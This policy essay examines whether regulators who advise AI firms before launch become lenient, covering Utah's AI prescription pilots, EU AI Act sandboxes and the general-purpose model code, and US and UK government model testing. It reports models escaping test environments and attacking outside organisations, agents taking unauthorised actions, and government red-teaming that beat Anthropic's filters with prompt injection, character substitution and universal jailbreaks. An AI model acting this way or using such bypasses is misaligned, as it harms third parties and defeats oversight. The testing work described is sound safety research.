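Utah added three more health pilots to the scheme in October 2026. In one of them, Nolla Health will use AI to write first-time prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The new pilots have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), which should make their results easier to trust than figures from a company's own doctors.

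In November the office posted a draft law for the legislature's 2027 session. Under the draft law, AI would need an agreement like Doctronic's to treat patients in Utah before a clinician has reviewed its decision, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Checking only a sample of decisions, or checking them after they reach the patient, would not count as a proper review, so the later stages of Doctronic's trial would still need an agreement.

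If legislators pass this version, the AI office will become a permanent gatekeeper, much as Canada's securities regulators did when they kept renewing waivers for crypto platforms. Refusing or ending an agreement would be a powerful sanction, because the company would have no other legal way to operate in the state. But as with the crypto platforms, the sanction would become harder to use as the service grew.

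The draft would also make lawsuits a stronger check. No agreement could waive liability for malpractice, and patients could sue whoever controls such an AI as if it were a health care provider. Unlike a regulator running a sandbox, a jury would have no stake in the sandbox's success. The other obvious check at present is the FDA, which is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care. The FDA told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbots, but it has signalled a hands-off approach, and Doctronic would not say whether it had sought the agency's permission.

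### Why no sanctions have followed

The AI Airlock has covered so few products that the lack of sanctions against them could be due to chance. If a regulator took action over one AI device in 50 each year (an invented rate) and treated Airlock products like any others, there would be about an 80% chance of it taking no action over any of the 11 in a given year. The products have also had little time to draw sanctions. The first finished testing in 2025, and some may not be on sale yet, whereas the FCA fined Monzo nine years after the bank got its licence.

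In Utah, good safeguards are the more likely explanation so far. A doctor approves each refill, so the AI's mistakes should rarely reach a patient. That protection weakens in the trial's later stages, so the state has not yet faced the hardest version of the decision.

Evidence that a regulator is reluctant to sanction would be a breach that it ignored, and no such breach is publicly known in any of the three schemes. Utah's refusal to suspend the trial isn't an example, because the board did not accuse Doctronic of breaking the agreement. The refusal shows that the state would not stop its own trial merely because most of its medical board asked. It is unknown whether the state would stop the trial after a patient was seriously hurt.

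Better data would not be hard to collect. The MHRA publishes safety alerts and recalls, and someone could check them each year for the 11 Airlock products and for similar devices that did not take part. Nobody seems to have done this for any health sandbox. Utah's office has to report its findings to legislators every November, and could include each breach it found and how it responded.

Utah could also have made its own decision easier to judge. Boyd and Steinagel told the medical board that they could cancel the trial if it missed its safety benchmarks. But the agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, without setting a minimum score. Officials could in good faith call 91% agreement good enough, or 80%. If they had set a minimum in writing before the first patient signed up, and let someone who had not signed the agreement decide whether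 Doctronic had met it, outsiders could tell whether the trial continued because it was safe or because its sponsor did not want to stop it.

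## The EU's AI Act, where one system both guides and fines

Utah offered advice and leniency to one company, Doctronic, by contract, while the EU has written a similar bargain into general law. Under its AI Act, national authorities run sandboxes for AI products and can also punish the firms that make them. The European Commission's AI Office advises the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and since August 2026 it can also fine them.

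### How an AI Act sandbox works

The Act's strictest duties fall on makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applicants. Makers must manage these systems' risks, check their data for bias and make sure people can oversee them. Ahern (2025) explains in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that no public authority authorises these systems before sale. Instead, makers follow technical standards and go through a "conformity assessment", as makers of many other products do.

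Article 57 lets a firm work through its duties with officials before launch. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the firm and the authority agree on a plan for a limited period. Officials supervise the tests, which can take place in real-world conditions. They also help identify risks and explain what the law requires. The firm must reduce any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If it can't, the authority can suspend the test or the firm's participation, and must tell the AI Office. This power is narrower than Utah's, which can end its agreement with Doctronic for any reason, but at least a second body hears about the problem.

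When the firm leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the tests and their results. The authorities that police the market and the independent bodies that certify some products must take the report "positively into account" to speed up the conformity assessment. Ahern points out that taking part does not create a presumption that the system complies, as following official standards can.

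The firm remains liable for any damage its tests cause to other people. But if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities can't fine it for breaking the Act. The protection can extend to other laws. For instance, if a data protection authority helped supervise the test and gave guidance on complying with privacy law, it can't impose fines under that law either.

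Article 57 leaves the authorities' other powers intact, but requires them to use their discretion in sandbox projects "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI". This is the outlook that critics of sandboxes worry officials will drift towards. The authority that advises a company may also later enforce the rules against it, because the Act defines a national competent authority as one that either polices the market or oversees the certifying bodies, according to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. For medicines, the European Ombudsman suggested that different officials do the advising and the enforcing, but Article 57 doesn't require this.

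### Few sandboxes and unfinished rules

Every member state originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments published in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), gave them another year. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*, the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. They also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

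The Commission must also adopt detailed rules on how firms enter and leave a sandbox and on what terms. It published a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (European Commission, 2025), in December 2025 and asked for comments by January. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) still call it a draft in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, and the Commission does not seem to have adopted a final version by early December 2026.

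Spain had the only working sandbox in August 2025, according to a count by Ahern. Five other countries were setting theirs up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) still used this count the following April. More sandboxes may have opened since Ahern's count, but there does not seem to be a newer one for the whole EU. Spain began with 12 high-risk systems and, in December 2025, published compliance guidelines for everyone else based on that experience.

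Nobody knows yet whether the exemption from fines makes authorities lenient. The high-risk duties don't apply until the end of 2027, so a firm in Spain's sandbox cannot have broken them, and the lack of fines isn't evidence of how the authorities will behave.

A little evidence suggests that the advice can prevent problems. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues took part in a pilot run by EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that is helping countries prepare their sandboxes. An Italian start-up brought an AI assistant that helps companies write privacy assessments. Testers found that some malicious prompts got past its safeguards. The start-up strengthened the safeguards, and the assistant resisted more attacks in a second round. The test results went into an appendix to the exit report. But EUSAIR was standing in for a regulator and cannot fine anyone, so the pilot could not show how an adviser behaves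 when it also has to enforce.

### A hiring tool that passes its tests and then discriminates

Suppose a start-up makes software that shortlists job applicants. The sandbox authority advises the start-up to compare how the software treats men and women. In the test, the software shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 190 of 1,000 women. The officials are satisfied and record the result in the exit report.

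In this invented example, a journalist finds a year after launch that the software rejects nearly all women over 50. The problem was already in the test data, where the software had shortlisted 184 of the 800 younger women but only six of the 200 older women, while older men did as well as younger men. Nobody had looked at age and sex together, and an average can easily hide a problem like this.

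The rejected women could seek compensation under discrimination law, and Article 57 would not stop them. It is less clear whether the authority could fine the start-up. According to *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, the exemption applies to infringements "during this process". If "this process" means the time in the sandbox, the start-up lost its protection when it left. This seems the better reading, because a sandbox is meant to last for a limited time before launch. The exemption also refers only to "prospective providers", which suggests firms not yet selling the system.

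However, the exemption has no stated end date. The start-up could argue that it followed the guidance in good faith, and that the infringement happened because the guidance was inadequate. EU courts, like English ones, sometimes protect expectations that officials have created. The start-up's case would be much weaker if it had retrained the software after leaving, or if it had hidden the figures for older women, since it would then not have acted in good faith.

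Even if the exemption applied, it would block only fines. The authority could still order the start-up to fix the software or withdraw it from sale, which could hurt a company with one product more than a fine. The exemption also does not mention the employers who used the software, so they would have to defend themselves separately.

The officials would face an awkward decision. They recommended the test that missed the problem, and the start-up's best evidence would be a report the officials wrote. Ordering a withdrawal would draw attention to the test and the report, but doing too little about a problem already in the news might be worse.

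An authority in another country would have no mistake of its own to hide, but it might also be unable to fine the firm, because Article 58 requires that taking part in a sandbox has the same legal effects across the EU. If the exemption from fines continues after a firm leaves the sandbox, poor advice in one country could prevent fines in the other 26. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by stating in its detailed rules that the exemption covers only what happens before a firm leaves.

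### Whether one authority can do both jobs

Ahern writes that the Act expects each country to encourage innovation, guide firms through the law, supervise those firms and enforce the law. She thinks building the capacity to run sandboxes is a considerable challenge. The Act covers a much wider range of risks than financial sandboxes do, from physical safety to discrimination.

The law also makes it hard for an authority to limit how much advice it gives. Under Article 58, sandboxes must keep up with demand, answer applicants within three months and generally be free for small firms. The FCA can turn away most applicants to its sandboxes, but an EU authority that did so might be breaking the law. Neither article sets a similar deadline for investigating a firm that has already launched its system.

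If an authority had ten AI specialists and each sandbox firm took up half of one specialist's time, twelve firms, the number of systems in Spain's sandbox, would leave four specialists for everything else, and twenty firms would leave none. The authority would then bring few cases against any firm, advised or not, and critics might blame regulatory capture when the cause was a staff shortage.

Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, think a regulator can manage alone if it only gives legal guidance, but needs technical experts if it also wants to test the system. It could hire them or pay independent evaluators, who would also have less reason to defend the regulator's advice.

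In the engagements Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues describe, the technical tester chooses the tests in consultation with the firm, and the authority can insist on a minimum set. They acknowledge that a firm with influence over the choice has a conflict of interest, because it can make its product look good by leaving out a test. Their software records which tests the participants selected, so that the authority can see what is missing. Such a record would have helped in the hiring example, where the comparison was left out by mistake.

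Differences between countries could make the problem worse. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more resources than others, and that firms may deliberately choose a less strict sandbox. They would have good reason to, since participation counts equally everywhere. Weak authorities might then attract the firms that most need close supervision. Governments are also under pressure to make sandboxes easy to use. In December 2026 they agreed on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, calling for low administrative burdens on authorities and firms, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

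Still, as with medicines, completely separating advice from enforcement would waste scarce expertise. A reasonable compromise would be to let the officials who supervised a test give evidence to an investigation but have someone else decide its outcome.

The sandboxes could also produce the data that is missing for the FCA's sandbox. Authorities must report on them every year, including on incidents, and publish at least a summary. If the reports also listed any later sanctions against participating firms, researchers could start comparing those firms with others.

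### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Office may soon run its own sandbox. The Omnibus allows it to open one for the AI systems it supervises, mainly products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office has been combining advice with supervision for the models themselves since 2025.

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act describes these duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a more detailed, voluntary code of practice. The code appeared on 10 July 2025, only 23 days before the duties began.

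The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to makers of the most capable models. They promise to decide in advance how much risk they will accept of, for example, a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. They also send the AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral all signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

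In guidelines it published that July, the Commission encouraged companies to stay in close informal contact with the AI Office while they train their most capable models. This contact counts as pre-launch advice because it concerns a particular company's unreleased product. The Commission also promised that if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately, the office would assume good faith and work with them rather than treat them as having broken the rules. Full enforcement, with fines, would begin in August 2026.

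Signing the code has benefits beyond the first year. The Commission said it would mainly check whether signatories were following the code. Companies that didn't sign would have to explain how else they were complying with the Act, and could expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

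Some of this difference is fair, because a signatory has already told the office how it intends to comply, so the office has less to ask. But a later count of fines could mislead, because closer questioning will probably uncover more breaches at non-signatories, and the companies that signed may already have been closest to meeting the code.

The office's promise to be patient with signatories limited it very little at first, because it couldn't fine anyone for the first year. Google, which had signed, was no safer from fines that year than Meta, which had refused. The promise would matter only if the Commission later wanted to punish a signatory for something it did during that year, and such a case came up almost immediately.

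### The first requests for information

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

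Shortly before that date, two signatories disclosed serious incidents. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Commission officials said on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

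*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported the Commission's demand on 9 October, less than ten weeks after the new powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests went to makers of the world's most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

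The Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. No fine or order against a maker of a general-purpose model is publicly known.

After a year of informal cooperation, the AI Office still demanded information from companies that had signed its code. This counts against the strongest version of the critics' argument. However, a request for information is a mild step, and because the incidents were already public, even an office reluctant to act against companies it had advised would have had a reason to do so. A formal request about a failure known only to the office and the company would be stronger evidence of independence, but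 outsiders might never hear of it.

We can also learn little from the requests about how the office treats signatories compared with other companies. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, who may have included non-signatories. Meta has not reported a similar incident that would allow a comparison.

If the Commission drops the matter, it may be because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The lawyers who doubt this have a serious argument. If the incidents did count, officials could use the duty to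 assess risks to regulate research that the Act deliberately exempts.

The dates also make things awkward for the Commission, because the incidents happened before August 2026, during the year when it had promised to be patient with signatories. That promise was about companies that had not yet carried out all their commitments, and applying it to models that hacked other organisations would be a stretch. But a company might argue that its controls on testing were among the measures it was still putting in place, with the office's encouragement.

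### Whether early leniency becomes a habit

The office had good reasons to be patient in the first year. The companies had about three weeks to study the code before their duties began, and official technical standards did not yet exist. If the office had threatened to punish every shortcoming, more companies might have followed Meta and refused to sign, and it would have learned less about how they test their models. The leniency was also public and had an end date, so if the office overlooked a late document that year, that is no reason to suspect favouritism.

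The EU's AI Office may keep finding the same reasons to delay enforcement. Companies release new models every few months, each with risks that nobody has assessed, so officials can always say that everyone is still learning. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which gives the office another reason to wait. It also relies on companies to keep it informed, and may fear that a large fine would make them less open. Temporary measures can last for years, as in Canada, where securities regulators were still renewing temporary permissions for crypto platforms six years after granting the first one.

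The requests in October suggest that leniency has not yet become a habit, at least after a public scandal. The Commission's next step may not show whether it has become lenient, because the Act lets it close a case without a fine. If a company offers to reduce a serious risk during talks with the office, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that no further action is needed. That could be the best result for safety, since it would fix the problem sooner than years of litigation over a fine, but it could also let the Commission avoid punishing a company it has advised. Publishing what the company promised and why it was not fined would help outsiders check whether the Commission treats companies that never signed the code the same way.

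## How US and UK government institutes test frontier models

Companies voluntarily give the American and British institutes their frontier models to test, often before release. Unlike the EU's AI Office, the institutes cannot insist on testing a model or fine the company. They also cannot order a company to delay a launch.

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its US counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it was called CAISSI. The added S stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

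### What the companies agreed to

The American institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The companies agreed to let it test major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later renegotiated both agreements to fit its own priorities. A Commerce Department spokesperson said they now "reflect updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Such documents usually record the parties' intentions without binding them.

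Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. Meta was not among the five companies that had signed. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, or none. Testers learn little about what information a model could provide on nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them. Without the refusals, they can see what a criminal might get by defeating the safeguards. Experts from other government agencies can join the tests, some of which may take place in classified facilities.

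NIST presents the agreements as a way of "driving voluntary product improvements" and calls CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government. This is pre-launch advice, much like a regulator's sandbox. But NIST did not say how soon CAISI must give a company its results, what happens if the company launches before the tests are finished, or how many of the 40 evaluations had led a company to change or delay a model. That last number would be more useful than the total because, as SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) argues, the centre's credibility depends on whether its assessments affect what companies release.

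In April 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. By its first anniversary that November, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and described the findings as preliminary.

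### What a test involves

UK AISI has described its methods in more detail than CAISI has. It mainly tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, whether they can act without human control, whether they have harmful effects on society and whether their safeguards are weak. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* divides the work into three tiers. The first is automated testing, which the institute can complete and report on within one or two weeks. If the results are worrying, specialists spend another week or two trying to draw out more of the model's capabilities.

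The third tier can take several weeks. Experts attack the model in depth, and the institute may run a "human uplift" study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others use only ordinary tools such as internet search. This type of study comes closest to measuring the danger, because a model may answer exam questions about viruses well but still not help a beginner much in a laboratory.

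If the institute ran all three tiers in sequence and the last took three weeks, it would need five to seven weeks. A company that hands over its model two weeks before launch will get automated results and perhaps some expert testing, but not an uplift study. UK AISI names tight deadlines before release as a key challenge. It also acknowledges that its testers may miss some of what a model can do, so a reassuring result may just mean they ran out of time.

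Neither institute claims that passing its tests makes a model safe. In its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it was "not a regulator", that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'" and that it was not responsible for companies' release decisions. It also said in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that it never endorses a model's safety. NIST describes CAISI's work as "measurement science" and does not mention approval.

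Customers may still hear that a government has tested a model and feel reassured. The business magazine Raconteur warned companies buying AI that UK AISI's remit is narrow and that they must do their own checks. For example, a bank that wants a chatbot to explain mortgages learns almost nothing about the chatbot's accuracy from a test of whether the underlying model can hack a computer network.

### A joint test of Anthropic's filters

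In September 2025 Anthropic described how both institutes had attacked the safeguards on two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The safeguards, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, are separate AI filters that read the user's messages and the model's replies. They block exchanges that break a written set of rules, especially exchanges that could help someone build a weapon.

According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers could slip misleading instructions past the filters, a technique called prompt injection. SecureWorld gives the example of falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the exchange. Burges Salmon also reports that the testers could disguise forbidden text by putting it in code or substituting characters, so that the filters no longer recognised it. They found "universal jailbreaks", single methods that work on many forbidden questions, and automated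 the process of refining an attack until it succeeded.

Anthropic responded by redesigning the safeguards and improving particular filters. The redesign was probably more valuable, because an attacker can often reword a universal jailbreak to get around a single patch. In separate work, CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for a user. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day.

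These are some of the clearest examples of advice preventing harm, since government testers found real faults and the companies fixed them. They also depended on close cooperation. The AI Security Institute said in its post about the work that Anthropic and OpenAI had provided "non-public tooling and safeguard details". An outside attacker might have taken much longer to find the same faults, or might have found them and sold them.

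UK AISI referred readers to the companies' own websites for the details, so each company decided how to describe its failures to the public. It makes sense to let a company publish first, because publishing an attack that still works is dangerous. But once the company has fixed the fault, the tester could publish its own account, including any warning the company chose to ignore. If only the company writes about the test, readers will mostly hear about faults that it fixed.

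The cooperation also gives the institutes a stake in the safeguards, much as the FCA gained a stake in the safeguards it helped sandbox firms design. If someone later used Claude to make a weapon, the institutes might want to believe that the attacker had found a new method. But their records would show which methods they had warned Anthropic about, which could help whichever authority had the power to act.

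### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which added a second testing arrangement, led by security agencies. The order requires officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these tests to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

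The order also directs officials to design a voluntary scheme with AI companies. A company could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. These partners would get early access so they can protect important systems, such as power networks, before criminals have similar tools. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

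Thirty days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. At UK AISI's pace, thirty days would allow the first two tiers of testing and part of the third, leaving little time for the company to fix a fault and the government to check the fix. The NSA may be faster, since it would be testing only for hacking. The order rules out using this scheme to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If the tests went badly, officials could urge the company to wait but could not use this section of the order to force it to.

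The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside could catch a mistake. The federation suggests bringing in research centres that already do classified work for the government and take no money from AI companies. Agencies would still make the final decision. A second group of experts would need time, which is also a drawback of the European Ombudsman's similar idea for medicines.

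The order gave officials 60 days to design the scheme. On 3 August, two days after that deadline, a White House official said the tests were final (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and the company's upcoming models.

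As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News. The government could publish the scheme's rules while keeping the test questions secret. Some secrecy makes sense, since a company that knew the exact questions could train its model to do well on them, and UK AISI keeps its methods confidential for a similar reason. But outsiders need to know how long a company should wait and what it should do about a bad result. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a company that launched early broke a promise.

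### CAISI stops publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share its findings within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

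The public evidence suggests that the reports were paused for reasons other than the companies' wishes, though critics of pre-launch advice might suspect otherwise. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI only the week before. The Journal linked the pause to fears that criminals could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report on what a model can do might help them choose which model to use. A struggle between agencies over who should do the testing may also have contributed.

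The pause also stopped reports that were useful to the administration. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI publish again, and praised its work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI could test them without the company's cooperation. It could also criticise DeepSeek without risking access to the next model, which is not true of OpenAI or Anthropic. The DeepSeek reports therefore show little about how openly CAISI would criticise an American company.

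CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the White House would soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

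The centre still publishes some work. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A guide like this could improve testing by others, but the public cannot learn from it how any particular company's model performed.

### The dispute over British access

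UK AISI continued to publish its test results. In April 2026 it reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, in three of ten attempts. In May it reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). That difference could easily be chance, but the newer version was also the first model to complete the institute's second simulation, in three of ten attempts, so the model probably had improved.

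Such reports are useful, but they do not prove that the institute is independent, because a company may not mind hearing that its model is the most capable yet. In August, UK AISI's testers caught OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents taking unauthorised actions in the institute's laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This is better evidence of independence, because no company would want to advertise such misbehaviour.

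On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic let comparable American organisations test the model, and did not publicly explain why it had not given it to UK AISI. The British government did not criticise the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and noted that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

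A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

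There is some logic to this, because if a new model can find flaws in software that the US government uses, officials would want to repair them before more people have the model. But Britain is a close ally, and its institute had handled unreleased models for more than two years. The order of testing also matters when time is short. If a company allows four weeks for outside tests and the American government uses three, UK AISI has one week left, barely enough for its automated tests.

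The request's timing also made it more visible. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It is not clear whether UK AISI saw any of the three models before launch.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and American companies could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. The restriction became public and ended within about three weeks, and none of the parties has explained in detail why it began or stopped.

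### How independent are the institutes?

Neither institute can punish a company, so its closest equivalent to a sanction is publishing a bad result. Companies have some influence over that because they can refuse to hand over their next model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made this criticism in 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

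The White House's request explains why Anthropic withheld that model much better than revenge does, even though the decision came within weeks of UK AISI's unflattering findings about AI agents. The company was coordinating access with the US government and said that it wanted to include international partners as quickly as possible. OpenAI, whose agents had also misbehaved, let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, although it may have arranged this before the findings came out. There is no public example of a company clearly withdrawing access to punish a critical report, but it is impossible to know how often testers have softened a report for fear of losing access.

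The institutes also need information that only the companies have, such as how the safeguards work, which version the company will release and what has changed since the last test. The two Mythos results from April and May show how quickly a finding can become outdated. If a company keeps training a model after handing it over, the institute must rely on the company to say so. Hilary Allen's worry about officials who learn about an industry mainly from the industry itself applies only partly here, because the institutes' staff run their own experiments. If a model escapes its controls in one of them, that result does not depend on the company's opinion of the model.

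Some of these staff used to work for the companies. The AI Security Institute advertises that its technical team includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A good team would be hard to build without such people, because few people outside the leading labs have worked on the most capable models. Their experience helps them question what a company tells them, but they may also be reluctant to embarrass former colleagues or a company they hope to rejoin.

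The American government handled this problem clumsily in spring 2026. It chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Burns gave up shares in Anthropic and moved across the country for the job, but lost it after four days when White House officials raised concerns about those ties to Anthropic, SecureWorld reports. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to loosen its limits on military use of its AI. Removing Burns may have reduced Anthropic's influence over CAISI, but it also showed the centre's staff how easily the White House could remove their director. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

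Political direction is therefore a more immediate threat to CAISI than the companies. The centre has no permanent basis in law and a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. In 2026 officials stopped its reports and forced out a director, and they are said to have drawn its staff closer to the White House. This does not show that they changed a test result. But if CAISI found a serious fault in a model whose maker was in favour with the president, the public would have to trust the White House to let the centre report it.

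UK AISI has more money and more freedom to publish, but it is also part of the government and decides for itself what to release. It aims to publish only some of its results because others contain commercial secrets or sensitive security information. Parliament has had trouble questioning it. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for an answer. The institute then proposed a date when the committee's members were away. This looks more like poor organisation than secrecy, but an institute that keeps most of its results private has particular reason to answer elected politicians' questions promptly.

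### The case for trust

The institutes' defence is that companies give them access because they are not regulators. UK AISI describes its role as a "constructive partner" to the companies it tests, and Senator Budd praised CAISI as a "trusted resource" for them. A company that expects help may send engineers who can explain how a filter works and where they suspect it is weak, while one that expects to be fined for a fault has a reason to send lawyers and answer only the questions it is asked. If Anthropic had refused to share how its filters work internally, as it could have, both institutes would probably have found fewer faults.

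The companies also benefit from free testing by people with access to classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, which no private firm could easily offer. SecureWorld adds that taking part lets companies show they are responsible and helps them shape what governments consider safe. These benefits give them a reason to keep cooperating even when they dislike the results, so the institutes may have more room to be critical than they think.

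Still, other regulators show that companies can trust an agency that has legal power over them. Banks give their supervisors a lot of private information, partly because the supervisors can demand it, and participants in the FCA's sandbox mostly liked their case officers. When the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered did not satisfy the EU's AI Office, it could formally demand more, whereas CAISI could only have asked again.

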